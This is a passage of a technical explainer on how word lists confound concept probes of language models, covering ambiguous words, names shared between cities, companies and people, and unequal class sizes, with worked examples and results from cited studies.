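# Confounds in concept-probing datasets: ambiguous words, shared names and unequal class sizes

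## What a concept probe measures and what its word list contributes

A concept probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text to predict what comes next. They use the probe to test whether those activations separate words in one category from other words. A probe for "city" takes the activations for *Lisbon* or *carrot* and outputs yes or no. When it correctly classifies words it was not trained on, people tend to conclude that the model has an internal notion of a city.

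The review *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces the method to studies from 2015 that predicted properties of words from word embeddings, which are fixed vectors, one per word. Researchers have since trained probes for part of speech, verb tense, the location of places and the truth of statements. Probes are easier to run than to interpret, because the score depends on more than the model. Belinkov writes a probe's performance as a function of the probe, the model, the model's training data and the probe's dataset of labelled examples.

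The probing dataset, which for a concept probe is a word list, has received little scrutiny. Belinkov wrote in 2021 that the effect of its size and composition was "not well studied", and Jin and Rinard's *Latent Causal Probing* (2024) still listed dataset size as a neglected question.

### How a probe is built

A concept-probing dataset starts with a word list. A *word* here is a distinct string, such as *Paris*, and an *occurrence* is one appearance of it in a sentence, so a text that mentions Paris five times has one word and five occurrences. The *class* is the set of words with the label, such as all the listed cities. The *negative set* is everything the probe must tell apart from the class.

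Researchers can build such a list automatically. *Can AI Mature a Model's Geometry?* (2026) takes its categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and ranks the words in each category by frequency. The paper acknowledges that, because the lists were not curated by hand, they contain proper names and words with several meanings.

A probe's negative examples matter as much as its positive ones. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, give the example of a probe for politicians. If the dataset contains only people's names, some of politicians and some not, a signal for political content in general would work just as well, because the negatives never include phrases like "The Democratic Party". If the negatives are random tokens instead, few of them concern people, so a signal for "person" would be mistaken for one for politicians.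 Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, tried to avoid such problems by using matched pairs of sentences. In one pair for the concept of ambition, the first sentence has a man announcing that he aims to reach a million followers, and the second has a woman posting that the followers need to see something. The sentences share a structure and a topic, but only the first contains ambition.

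The words then go through the model, which splits text into *tokens*, units of a fixed vocabulary that may be whole words or pieces of words, and computes a vector for every token at every layer. The researcher has to choose which vector will represent the word. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, presented place names and people's names without a surrounding sentence and used the vector at the last token. With the tokenizer of Pythia, a family of open models, 97% of those names span more than one token, and the median is three. At the bottom of the network, the vector therefore usually represents only a fragment of the name, and later layers have to add information from the other tokens.

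*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses the first piece instead. That is reasonable for a model such as XLM-R, which computes every position from the whole sentence. It would be a poor choice for a model that runs from left to right, where the vector at the first piece of *Copenhagen* contains nothing about the remaining pieces. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, sidestepped the matter: they probed 35 WordNet categories and admitted only words that are single tokens. (Their vectors were rows of the model's output matrix, one per token, rather than activations.)

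A word run through the model in a sentence gets a different vector for each occurrence, and the sentence can show which meaning is intended. Abdelwahab and colleagues used only sentences as examples, and tried both the last token's vector and the average over all tokens. The vector the researcher picks is called the word's *representation* at that layer.

The probe itself is usually a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

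p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the word's vector, w the weights, b the constant, and p the estimated probability that the word belongs to the class. A sum of 0 gives p = 0.5 and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88; anything above 0.5 counts as a yes. Training looks for the w and b that minimise

−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + α‖w‖²

over the N training rows, where y is 1 for members of the class and 0 for the rest. The bracketed part makes confident mistakes expensive. The final term penalises large weights, with a strength α that the researcher tunes on separate data. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses exactly this form to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Nothing in the formula refers to grammar, or to cities. The weights end up along whatever direction best separates the rows marked 1 from the rows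 marked 0, and those marks come from the list.

Llama-3-8B, one of the models that Abdelwahab and colleagues probed, has 4,096 numbers in each vector, so the probe has 4,096 weights. With 800 training words, that is enough to fit almost any labelling, whether or not the labels make sense. Control tasks measure this effect by assigning labels at random. The probe therefore has to be scored on held-out words. Abdelwahab and colleagues trained on 70% of their examples, used 10% for validation and tested on the remaining 20%.

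*Accuracy* is the share of held-out rows that the probe classifies correctly. *Recall* is the share of the class's members that it identifies. The *base rate* is the share of all rows that belong to the class. Suppose a test set has 200 rows, 80 of them cities, and the probe identifies 72 of the cities and correctly rejects 114 of the 120 other rows. The base rate is 80/200, or 40%, recall is 72/80, or 90%, and accuracy is (72 + 114)/200, or 93%.

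### What a high score supports

People draw conclusions of very different strength from a figure like that 93%. They may claim *predictability*, meaning that a simple classifier can predict the label from the vector. They may claim *encoding*, meaning that the vector represents the concept itself rather than just something that tends to accompany it. Or they may claim *use*, meaning that the model relies on this information when it produces text.

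Other papers draw similar distinctions. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) sorts the ways philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representations into states that carry information, states that a system could use, and states that it does use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a proposal by Harding that also separates bearing information about a property from using that information in a task. The levels do not match exactly across these schemes, but all of them distinguish the presence of information from its use by the system.

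A held-out score is direct evidence that a concept can be predicted from the vectors, but only for words like those on the list, and only when compared with a baseline. Belinkov gives the hypothetical example of a score of 87.8, which can't be judged high or low without one. Jin and Rinard add that the probe is given the labels during its own training, so its accuracy reflects both what the vectors contain and what the probe itself has learned. Low scores are even harder to interpret, because a linear probe may miss information that a different kind of probe could recover. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes work in which a nonlinear probe recovered the syntactic structure of sentences more accurately than comparable linear probes did, across several languages.

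The word list most distorts conclusions about whether a representation encodes a concept, because a probe can raise its score by using a feature that is correlated with the concept in the data. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) describes a probe trained for a concept on representations that lacked it but contained a feature for another label. When the two labels were unrelated in the data, the probe scored about 50%, which is chance and the correct result. Accuracy rose with the correlation between the labels, even though the representations still lacked the concept. In a companion case where the representation did contain the concept, the probe scored about 94.5% with unrelated labels, and correlation raised that score too.

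One way to check for this is to change the thing that the label is supposed to depend on and see whether the probe's output changes too. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026) did this with a robot-control model in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*. Their probe estimated how much of a task remained, with an R² of 0.95 on ordinary data, where 1 is perfect prediction. They then swapped the object named in the instruction, an apple for a pear, while keeping the camera images the same. The probe's output hardly changed. It had probably been relying on the images alone, which worked as long as instruction and image always agreed. Retraining at a different layer with swapped instructions made the probe respond to the wording, but R² on the ordinary data fell to 0.33, partly because the labels for the swapped cases were only rough approximations. The same problem applies to a probe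 trained on a list of cities. If two properties always vary together in the data, the score cannot show which of them the probe uses.

It is less obvious what should count as a mere correlate of a word's meaning. Barenholtz predicted the coordinates of places from static word embeddings, which are based on the words that appear near each word and do not process context. These reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59. Probes on Llama-2 reach around 0.9, but a good part of the signal is available from word associations alone. This seriously weakens the case that the probes have found a map, since a map is more than a set of associations. The implication for "city" is less clear, because appearing near *mayor*, *airport* and *suburb* is arguably a large part of what makes something a city word in text. A spelling pattern, or the fact that a string is not a person's name, is not part of a word's meaning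 in this way.

In the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) count "P is encoded" among the conclusions that probing can support, but they also warn that a part-of-speech probe may be picking up word frequency. Researchers therefore need to work on the data to rule out word frequency before they can conclude that part of speech is encoded.

Improving the word list cannot show that a model uses the concept a probe detects, because showing that requires intervening on the model. The evidence from such interventions is mixed. Belinkov's review describes a 2018 study in which Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for grammatical number to adjust a model's activations, which improved the model's verb agreement. It also describes a 2021 study in which Elazar and colleagues removed properties that probes could detect and found that high probe accuracy did not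 reliably mean a large loss of performance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) offers a possible reason for the disagreement. It breaks activations into separate features and finds that some affect both the probe and the model's true-or-false answers, while deleting others changes the probe's output but not the model's behaviour. An intervention that has no effect doesn't rule out use either, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, the model may hold the same information in more than one place.

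### An invented list

This example uses an invented list of 1,000 rows, each a distinct word with a single label. It illustrates how a list affects a score, and its results are not findings about any model.

| Rows | Number | Share of the list | Also people's names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 400 | 40% | 60 |
| Languages | 40 | 4% | 2 |
| Organisations | 160 | 16% | 40 |
| First names | 200 | 20% | all |
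| Common nouns | 200 | 20% | 0 |

A researcher trains a yes/no probe each for cities, languages and organisations. Each probe's negative set is every row outside its class, which comes to 600 rows for cities, 960 for languages and 840 for organisations. The third column of the table gives each probe's base rate. Strings such as *Austin* (a city), *French* (a language, and a surname) and *Ford* (a company) fall under "also people's names". Each string appears only once, under its label in the table, so *Austin* is a city row and is not repeated among the first names.

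The list contains no countries, rivers or mountains, which is the kind of gap that Gurnee and colleagues describe. A probe that detected places in general would score as well on this list as one that detected cities, so the accuracy figure would not show which of the two had been found.

The list can also distort the score in three ways that are not obvious from the categories, and each can raise or lower it. First, a word's label may not match what its vector mostly represents. If the vector for *Austin* is closer to those of people than to those of cities, the city probe will tend to miss it, whereas *Ford* may be easier for that probe to reject because it resembles a person's name. Second, a spelling pattern may be correlated with the label. The ending *-ish* helps the language probe with *Danish* and *Turkish* but hurts it on *Swahili*, which lacks the ending, and on *radish*, which has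 it but is not a language. Third, the classes differ in size. A probe that always predicts "no" is 96% accurate for languages with a recall of zero, while a probe that does learn to identify languages has at most 40 examples to learn from and may miss many that it would have recognised after training on a longer list.

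## Words with more than one meaning

*Apple* can mean a fruit or a company, but a word list usually gives it a single label. A language model that receives the word without context produces a vector shaped by both meanings, and the more common meaning tends to dominate. Whether a probe classifies *apple* correctly therefore depends partly on which meaning the list's compiler intended.

A model looks up the same starting vector for a token wherever the token appears. Training adjusts that vector on every occurrence, whatever the word means there, so the vector mixes the word's meanings. Later layers can add information from neighbouring words, but not when the word is shown alone. *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing* (Zhao, Dufter and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of *suit* in BERT, an early language model that reads a whole sentence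 at once. The vectors closest to the starting vector for *suit* include those for *lawsuit*, *slacks* and *suited*.

### The weighted-sum model

A simple model of this mixing treats the word's vector as a sum of *sense vectors*, each weighted by how often the word has that meaning:

v = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …, where αᵢ = nᵢ / (n₁ + n₂ + …)

Here vᵢ is the vector the word would have if it always carried meaning i, and nᵢ is the number of times it occurs with that meaning. The most frequent meaning is the *dominant sense*. The model comes from research on static word embeddings. Arora and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a word's vector is a linear combination of its sense vectors. The model describes the later layers of a language model less exactly, since they transform their inputs nonlinearly.

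Suppose that 80% of the occurrences of *apple* refer to the company and 20% to the fruit (the numbers in this example are invented). The word's vector is then v = 0.8 v(company) + 0.2 v(fruit), and a linear probe's score for the word is the same weighted average of its scores for the two meanings. If a food probe with a constant of zero gives 5 for the fruit vector and −3 for the company vector, its score for the word is 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 3 = −1.4. This is a probability of about 0.20, so the probe doesn't classify *apple* as a food. An organisation probe with the values reversed gives 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 3 = 3.4, a probability of about 0.97.

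With these values, the food probe would output yes only if the fruit sense made up more than three eighths of the occurrences. If the two sense vectors were added with a weight of 1 each, the probe would give 5 − 3 = 2, a probability of 0.88, and its output would be yes. Both sums contain the fruit vector, but the company vector outweighs it in the frequency-weighted sum.

### A test with Wikipedia links

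Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019), in *Probing for Semantic Classes*, ran this comparison on real data. They needed a large text with the meaning of each ambiguous word marked, so they used Wikipedia's links. An editor who links *apple* to the page about the company has in effect labelled that occurrence. The researchers mapped the linked pages to 34 broad classes, including location, organization, language, person and food. They started from 113 finer types but found them too noisy. For example, every mention of Karl Marx was labelled as both author and politician.

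The resulting text has about 550 million tokens and 276,000 labelled words, most of which belong to only one class. The researchers took every word with several classes, added an equal number of words with one class, and divided these into training and test sets of 44,250 words each. Half of the words in each set have several classes, and the average is 1.75 classes per word. Because the dataset has far more ambiguity than a typical word list, it is good for studying rare senses but a poor guide to how large the problem is elsewhere.

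They then trained SkipGram, which learns a word's vector by predicting the words around it. From the ordinary text they got one vector for *apple*. To get sense vectors, they replaced each labelled occurrence with a separate item for its class, such as *apple* as food or *apple* as an organisation, and trained again. They then added up each word's sense vectors to make two artificial vectors, one weighted by frequency and one with equal weights.

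A separate yes/no probe for each class had to find every class a word belongs to, so *apple* counts as a positive example for both food and organization. The score is F1, the harmonic mean of recall and *precision*, which is the share of the probe's yes answers that are correct. It pools the decisions of all 34 probes, so common classes influence it more than rare ones. Random guessing in proportion to the size of each class scores .273. The results for vectors of 300 numbers were:

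| Word vectors | Logistic regression | Neural network with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | .745 | .787 |
| Frequency-weighted sum of senses | .699 | .752 |
| Equal-weight sum of senses | .800 | .832 |

The two kinds of sum contain the same sense vectors, so the gap of about ten points between them under logistic regression must come from the weights. A lack of room in a single vector therefore can't explain why probes miss rare meanings, since the equal-weight sum is also a single vector and probes recover more from it. Ordinary vectors score between the two sums, which suggests that SkipGram gives rare senses somewhat more weight than their frequency would. The equal-weight sum's score of .800 is a reference point, because building that sum requires first labelling every occurrence.

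The neural network beat logistic regression on all three kinds of vector, so the vectors contain some information about ambiguous words that a linear probe cannot extract.

Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues also measured recall by *dominance*, the share of a word's occurrences that have a given meaning. For ordinary vectors, recall fell sharply when dominance was below 30%. For frequency-weighted sums, the drop began at 40%, while for equal-weight sums, recall was still about 90% at a dominance of 30%. Even the equal-weight sums did worse on the rarest meanings, probably because SkipGram had few examples to learn those sense vectors from. The absolute number of occurrences also mattered, and all three kinds of vector did well on meanings with more than 20.

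Recall was highest for words with only one class. For words with more than three classes, it stayed between 0.6 and 0.7 on ordinary vectors and was about 0.1 lower on frequency-weighted sums.

These thresholds don't carry over directly to a current language model, partly because the researchers converted the text to lower case, which merges *Apple* with *apple*. Many newer models have separate tokens for the two, and the capital letter helps distinguish the company from the fruit. It doesn't help with *Amazon*, which is capitalized both as a river and as a company.

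The vectors also indicate whether a word is ambiguous. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained another classifier to predict from a word's vector whether the word had one class or several. It was right for 81.2% of words, compared with 64.8% for a classifier given only the word's frequency. For words with six or more classes, its accuracy was close to 100%. On a second dataset with different classes, the advantage was smaller, 73.0% against 67.3%. Part of the classifier's success may come from full names of people, such as *Joe Girardi*, which seldom refer to anything else. They make up eight of the ten words that the classifier was most confident were unambiguous.

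Ambiguity can act as a cue for a concept probe. For example, if most of the city names on a list have a second meaning and most of the negative examples do not, a probe can gain accuracy by detecting ambiguous words without detecting cities.

### Evidence from language models

Christiansen, Gammelgaard and Søgaard (2023), in *Large language models converge toward human-like concept organization*, found a related pattern in language models, though they did not train class probes. They fitted a linear map from each model's word vectors to vectors computed from Wikidata, a database of facts about people, places and things. They then checked whether the map placed held-out words near their own entries. For OPT-6.7b, an open model from Meta, the right entry was among the 50 nearest for 59.5% of words with one meaning, 49.0% of words with two or three, and 38.5% of words with four or more. The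 order was the same for the largest model in each of four families and for all three sets of Wikidata vectors they tried.

Each word has only one correct entry in this test, so a word can fail because its vector lies near another of its meanings. Word frequency may also contribute, since common words tend to have more meanings and the comparison does not separate frequency from number of meanings.

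The same study compared places, people's names and common words. Places scored higher than names for every model and every set of Wikidata vectors, but not always higher than common words. With OPT-6.7b, places scored 29.9% and common words 20.3% on one set, while on another places scored 38.2% and common words 52.9%. A claim that models represent places better than common words would therefore depend on the researcher's choice of reference vectors.

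### Two explanations for one error

Suppose a probe for cities fails to classify *Bath* as a city. The model may not have learned that Bath is a city, or it may have learned this but still produce a vector that mostly represents bathing, the word's usual meaning. The probe's output and recall are the same in both cases.

The effect can make one class look better encoded than another. In the invented list from the previous section, suppose that 20 of the 400 cities and 40 of the 160 organisations have names with a more common everyday meaning, such as *Mobile* or *Shell*. If both probes find 95% of the other names and 25% of these, recall is (361 + 5)/400, or 91.5%, for cities and (114 + 10)/160, or 77.5%, for organisations. The whole 14-point gap comes from the choice of words, since by assumption the model handles both classes equally well.

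A false positive may likewise be either a probe error or a correct response to a meaning the label omits. If *bath* is labelled only as a common noun and the city probe classifies it as a city, the scorer records an error, although the probe may have detected a real meaning of the word. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues avoided this by labelling each word with all of its classes. With one label per word, a probe sensitive to rare senses gains recall on some rows and loses precision on others.

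Ambiguity can also raise a score when most members of a class share the same second meaning. *Danish*, *Turkish* and *French* are languages, but they are also adjectives for things from a country. A language probe trained on such words could learn to detect nationality adjectives, and it would score well on the invented list because none of the negatives are adjectives like *Brazilian* or *Australian*. The other meanings of *Bath* and *Mobile* have nothing in common, so they give a city probe no shortcut and mostly add errors.

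A researcher can partly separate the two explanations by looking at which words the probe misses. If the model lacks the concept, the misses should include plenty of cities with no other common meaning. If the misses are mostly words like *Bath*, the labels are more likely to be the problem. A more direct check is to put the word in a sentence where it can only mean the city.

For most purposes, a representation that leans towards a word's usual meaning is more useful than one that weights all meanings equally, so the pull of the dominant sense is not a defect in the model. When Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues used their vectors to identify the types of names in sentences, the ranking reversed: frequency-weighted sums scored 65.4, ordinary vectors 64.6 and equal-weight sums 61.6. With equal weights, the system labelled *Friday* a location in a sentence about an announcement made on a Friday,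 because there is a Friday Mountain.

### How far context resolves the ambiguity

When words appear in sentences, each occurrence can have its own label. Zhao and colleagues used the same Wikipedia dataset to measure how much context helps in BERT. *Airheads* is a sweet in some sentences and a film in others, so the food probe had positive and negative examples of the same word. F1 rose from layer to layer and levelled off at almost 85% near the top layer. The largest gain, about four points, came between layer 0 and layer 1.

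Most of the benefit came from a few nearby words. In a sentence stating that the Azande speak Zande, the probe could not identify *Zande* as a language from the word alone, since it is also the name of the people. With two words of context on each side, including *speak*, the probe classified it correctly. Some sentences lack such clues, and the probe could not identify *Goodfellas* as a film in a sentence that mentions only that an actor "had been in Goodfellas".

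However, context introduces another confound. Zhao and colleagues also tried a baseline that gave every word a random vector and represented each occurrence by the average over its sentence. The random vectors contain no information about meaning, and the test words did not appear in training, yet the baseline performed strongly, though clearly below BERT. The surrounding words can be enough to predict the class. A probe that classifies *Zande* as a language after *speak* may have detected little more than the preceding *speak*.

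Tufa, Beinborn and Vossen, in *A WordNet View on Crosslingual Contextualized Language Models*, examined directly whether context overcomes the dominant sense. In a small pilot with 21 ambiguous names, they trained probes on XLM-R, a multilingual model, to tell from a sentence whether a name referred to a place, an organisation or a person. These are the F1 scores for names that usually refer to a place or usually refer to an organisation:

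| Usual meaning of the name | Meaning in the sentence | Layer 0 | Layer 3 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Place | .82 | .90 | .90 |
| Place | Organisation | .38 | .63 | .53 |
| Organisation | Organisation | .81 | .93 | .85 |
| Organisation | Place | .24 | .85 | .59 |

Context helps most when a sentence uses an unusual meaning, but it does not close the gap, and part of the gain disappears by the last layer. The numbers probably overstate the model's own bias. The researchers drew training and test sentences at random from the same few names, so a probe at layer 0 could learn each name's usual label and repeat it. Unusual meanings are also rare within each group by definition, which lowers their F1 even for a decent probe.

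### Separating entities that share a name

*On Entity Identification in Language Models* (Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the vectors of one name fall into separate groups according to the thing it refers to. It covers five newer models, including GPT-2, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. In the paper's data, *Oxford* mostly refers to the city, but also to the university, a town in Mississippi and a parliamentary constituency. The paper measures a name's ambiguity by its entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of the name's uses that refer to entity i. With natural logarithms, the paper's counts give about 1.2 for *Oxford* and 0.2 for *Ohio*, which nearly always means the state and occasionally the river.

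For each entity, the researchers average the vectors of all its mentions to get a centre. They then assign every mention to the nearest centre to form clusters. *Purity* is the share of a cluster that belongs to its most common entity. *Inverse purity* is the share of an entity's mentions that end up in its own cluster. Suppose the city of Oxford has 10 mentions, and its cluster contains 9 of them plus 3 mentions of the university. The cluster's purity is 9/12, or 75%, and the city's inverse purity is 9/10, or 90%. The researchers average each measure over the whole dataset, weighting by size, and combine the two averages into an F1 score.

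They then plotted F1 against the ambiguity of the names and reported the area under the curve, where 1 means perfect separation at every level of ambiguity. The ambiguous part of the data had 602 names, 1,386 entities and about 30,000 sentences. Each of the five models scored between 0.80 and 0.89 at its best layer. Static embeddings from fastText, which give a name the same vector in every context, scored 0.35.

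In Llama-2 7B the score was 0.38 at layer 0, 0.81 at layer 1 and 0.87 at layer 8. In a plot of the vectors for *Georgia*, those for the country and the American state are mixed together at layer 0 and clearly separated at layer 8.

These figures are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. Sakata and colleagues also tested random vectors, drawing a new one for each occurrence, and these scored 0.67. Each occurrence contributes to the centre it is then compared with, so vectors can score fairly well just by differing from one another. At layer 0 of Llama-2, all occurrences of a token have the same vector, so some of the jump at layer 1 may come from the vectors starting to differ, whether or not they differ by meaning. The difference between 0.67 and 0.87 is a fairer estimate of what the model contributes.

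The researchers also reduced all the models' vectors to 20 dimensions before measuring, because random vectors with thousands of dimensions get near-perfect scores. They did this with linear discriminant analysis, which uses the entity labels to find the directions that best separate the groups. The result shows that such directions exist, much as a linear probe would, but not that the mentions form separate groups in the model's full space. The linear probes they trained as a check reached an F1 of about 0.9.

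Part of this test is harder than necessary for a city probe. The English Oxford and the one in Mississippi are both populated places, and both Georgias are locations, so the probe could still label them correctly if the model confused them. Confusing the city of Oxford with the university matters much more if the list also has a class of organisations.

### Which layer separates meanings best

*Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares vectors for words such as *bank* and *mouse* in sentences that call for different meanings. In GPT-2, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B, the two vectors for a word were furthest apart in the middle layers and moved partly back together in the late ones, but the models' next-word predictions differed most at the end. Moving a late-layer vector from one sentence into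 the other changed the predictions accordingly, so the distinction was still present and still affected the output. Similar late-layer vectors are therefore weak evidence that a model has merged two meanings. A trained probe may still tell the meanings apart, because it can give weight to a small but consistent difference that barely affects a measure of overall similarity.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports nearly the opposite pattern. Linear probes trained to identify word senses from a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model did best in the early layers, worse in the middle layers, and partly recovered in later ones. The two findings need not conflict. Vectors from different sentences can move apart for reasons unrelated to the word's meaning, such as the topic. The probes chose among the 1,000 most frequent senses in the training data, so recognising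 the word and guessing its usual meaning would often succeed. Early layers would be good at this because the word's identity is clearest there. Scott and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Ma and colleagues, which found that the best layer for separating senses differs between model families.

The position of the context also matters, because GPT-2 and Llama process text from left to right. In a sentence that begins "The bank of the river", one of Scott and colleagues' examples, the vector at *bank* cannot reflect *river*, so any distance measured there comes from the words before *bank*. Sakata and colleagues dealt with this by giving the model each sentence twice and taking the vector from the second copy, where it could reflect the whole sentence. A researcher who skips this step may conclude that the model failed to resolve an ambiguity, when the vector was taken before the words that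 would resolve it.

### Asking the model instead

One can also put an ambiguous word in a question and see which meaning the answer assumes. Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, did this with 49 names that refer to a company and to something else, such as *Amazon*, *Patagonia* and *Jaguar*. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. They first checked that every model could describe both meanings of each name, then inferred each model's preferred meaning by asking it to group the names by what they had in common.

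In the main test, models had to give a property that only one meaning of a name has, such as a founding year for a company or an area for a place. An answer counted as correct if it was about the right thing, even if its facts were wrong. Averaged over all prompts, the models chose the right meaning 85.3% of the time. When the question did not state the type of thing, they were right 85.4% of the time if it called for the preferred meaning and 74.5% if it called for the other. Stating the type raised these figures to 99.0% and 85.1%. Even with the type stated, one model asked for the birth date of "a person Boeing" replied that Boeing is a corporation.

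The weakness persists in newer models. *Inspicio* (2026) reviews more recent tests and reports that the strongest systems choose word senses almost as well as specialised ones but still make mistakes on rare senses.

Every model had passed the first check, so a lack of information about the second meaning cannot explain the errors. The results look like the dominance effect in word vectors, and Sedova and colleagues found that models tended to prefer the meaning with the more popular Wikipedia page. But the results do not show where the error arises. An answer depends on every layer and on how the model interprets the question, whereas a probe is trained on labelled examples and uses only one vector. The model may therefore represent the right meaning and still answer about the wrong one.

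Sakata and colleagues took the vector of a name from one text and inserted it into a question to Llama-2 13B about which of two similar entities, such as San Diego or San Francisco, the name referred to. With vectors from early layers, the model answered correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was higher for entities whose vectors were better separated, but the correlation was only about 0.18.

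## Cities, languages and organisations that share their names with people

In a *name collision*, one string names things of two classes. *Austin* is a city and a first name, *Ford* is a company and a surname, and *French* is a language and a surname. The cities *Austin*, *Charlotte* and *Florence* all have a person as their second meaning, unlike *Bath* and *Mobile*, and a probe can learn to detect that shared meaning. Whether this raises or lowers the probe's score depends largely on whether the negative set contains people.

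### How often names collide

Researchers who extract place names from text have dealt with shared names for decades. *Geo-Text Data and Data-Driven Geospatial Semantics* (2018) separates geo/geo ambiguity, where several places share a name such as *London*, from geo/non-geo ambiguity, where a name such as *Washington* may refer to a place or a person. *Digital gazetteers* (2025), a review of place-name databases, lists both as known difficulties. Geo/geo ambiguity is common. *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (2026) counts 8,745 of 51,249 names (17.1%) that belong to more than one place. This is mostly harmless to a city probe, because *London* is a city whether the text means the one in England or the one in Ontario.

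The available figures on names shared with people mostly count babies. FOX 13 Seattle's *These are the top city-inspired baby names in the US, data finds* (2026) reports a children's book publisher's comparison of 2024 birth records with the names of 300 of the most populous US cities. Nearly 77,000 babies had a matching name, including 12,564 Charlottes. These totals don't show how many of the 300 cities share their name with a first name, which is what someone compiling a list of cities would need to know. Axios (2022) found more than 1,300 US place names in Social Security birth records, but these include states and at least one mountain, Denali. Such counts also depend on a cut-off, because the Social Security Administration's *Beyond the Top 1000 Names* data leave out names with fewer than five occurrences, and counts based on first names miss surnames entirely.

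The choice of cities matters even more. *Geocoding multilingual texts*, a 2006 paper, lists famous people whose first and last names both match, or nearly match, the names of cities. There is a Tony in the United States and a Blair in Malawi, a Henry in Haiti and a Ford in Ireland. A simple lookup would find two cities in the name *Henry Ford*, so the researchers identified people's names first and then ignored any place names inside them. A list that includes small towns would contain many more of these names than a list of large cities. A small town's name is also more likely to be used mainly for people.

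Birth counts are a poor guide to which sense of a shared name is more common in text. Axios' *Georgia, Savannah are more popular among Georgia babies* (2022) reports that 3,459 girls were named Savannah in 2021, about half the 2007 peak of 7,050. A language model learns from text, where the city may well be mentioned more often than all the people named Savannah combined.

Organisations often take a founder's name. Belenzon, Chatterji and Daley (2017), in *Eponymous entrepreneurs*, found that about 19% of firms in a panel of more than 1.8 million had their owner's name. The rate for a probing list could be lower, because many owner-named firms add a word, as in *Smith Plumbing*, and the full string then no longer names a person. It could also be higher, because a company like *Disney* still shares its name with people long after its founder has stopped owning it. Word lists also tend to contain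 famous organisations, which are not a random sample of firms.

Languages share their names with people less often than with nationality adjectives and ordinary words, such as shoe *polish*. The nearest measurement is in *A Pragmatic Guide to Geoparsing Evaluation* (2018), where languages, homonyms and *demonyms* (words for a place's inhabitants) together made up about 4% of the place names in a collection of news articles. That figure does not separate out languages that are also people's names.

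These sources count births, firms and mentions in news text, so they can't show which class has the most names shared with people. The shares in the invented list are assumptions: 15% of the cities (60), 25% of the organisations (40) and 5% of the languages (2).

### How the negative set changes the effect

This estimate assumes that each probe detects the dominant sense of every word perfectly, and it excludes everyday words like *Bath* for now. If the person sense is dominant for half of the names each class shares with people, the probes miss 30 cities, 20 organisations and 1 language. Recall is then 92.5% (370/400) for cities, 87.5% (140/160) for organisations and 97.5% (39/40) for languages.

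Recall differs by up to ten points between classes, even though the probes correctly identify the sense that each vector mostly represents. The ranking of the classes also depends on how often the person sense dominates in each one. The company sense probably dominates more often in names shared by famous companies and their founders than the city sense does in names shared by cities and people. If the person sense dominates in only 10 of the 40 organisations, recall for organisations rises to 150/160, or 93.8%, which is higher than recall for cities.

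A string can also enter a dataset twice if someone builds each class list separately and then joins the lists. Suppose 30 of the 200 first names in a 1,000-row dataset are also among its 400 cities. *Austin*, for example, then has one row labelled 1 and another labelled 0. Without context, the two rows have identical vectors, so any classifier, linear or not, gives them the same output and gets exactly one wrong. The 30 pairs guarantee 30 errors, which caps accuracy at 97%.

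The cap does not determine recall. A probe that outputs yes for all 30 pairs has 100% recall and 93.0% precision (400/430), while one that outputs no for all of them has 92.5% recall and 100% precision. Training does little to favour either output, because the loss on a contradictory pair is lowest at p = 0.5, which is the decision boundary. Placing the words in sentences removes the cap, because the city and the person then get different vectors.

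If the researcher uses only common nouns as negatives, the collisions are no longer a problem, because *Charlotte* the person is still a name and so differs from *carrot*. However, the probe no longer needs any information about cities. The table shows how well two crude rules would do as city probes. One outputs yes for any name, and the other for anything except a person. Both rules use a word's usual meaning. As before, this is an everyday meaning for 20 of the cities and 40 of the organisations, and a person for 30 cities, 20 organisations and 1 language.

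| Negative set | Yes for any name | Yes for anything except a person | Best constant answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 common nouns | 96.7% | 61.7% | 66.7% |
| 200 first names | 63.3% | 95.0% | 66.7% |
| All 600 other rows | 62.0% | 59.1% | 60.0% |

Neither rule is about cities, but each scores at least 95% against one of the narrow negative sets. When the negatives are common nouns, the any-name rule accepts 380 of the 400 cities and rejects all 200 nouns. Against the full list, it also accepts most organisations and every language and first name, so it loses its advantage.

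The full list is still not safe, because a linear probe can add features together and could learn to accept names that do not refer to people. This rule would accept 350 cities, 39 languages and 100 organisations. Its accuracy would be 81.1%, 21 points above the constant answer, even though it doesn't distinguish a city from a language.

### Why a probe may use a feature it does not need

The crude rules matter less if the vectors contain a feature that identifies cities perfectly. One might expect training to find that feature and ignore the rest. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* proves that this can fail even under favourable conditions. The proof concerns *max-margin* classifiers, which place the decision boundary as far as possible from the closest training rows. It makes these assumptions:

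- The vector divides cleanly into concept features, which change when the concept changes, and other features. For a city probe, "is a name" would be one of the others.
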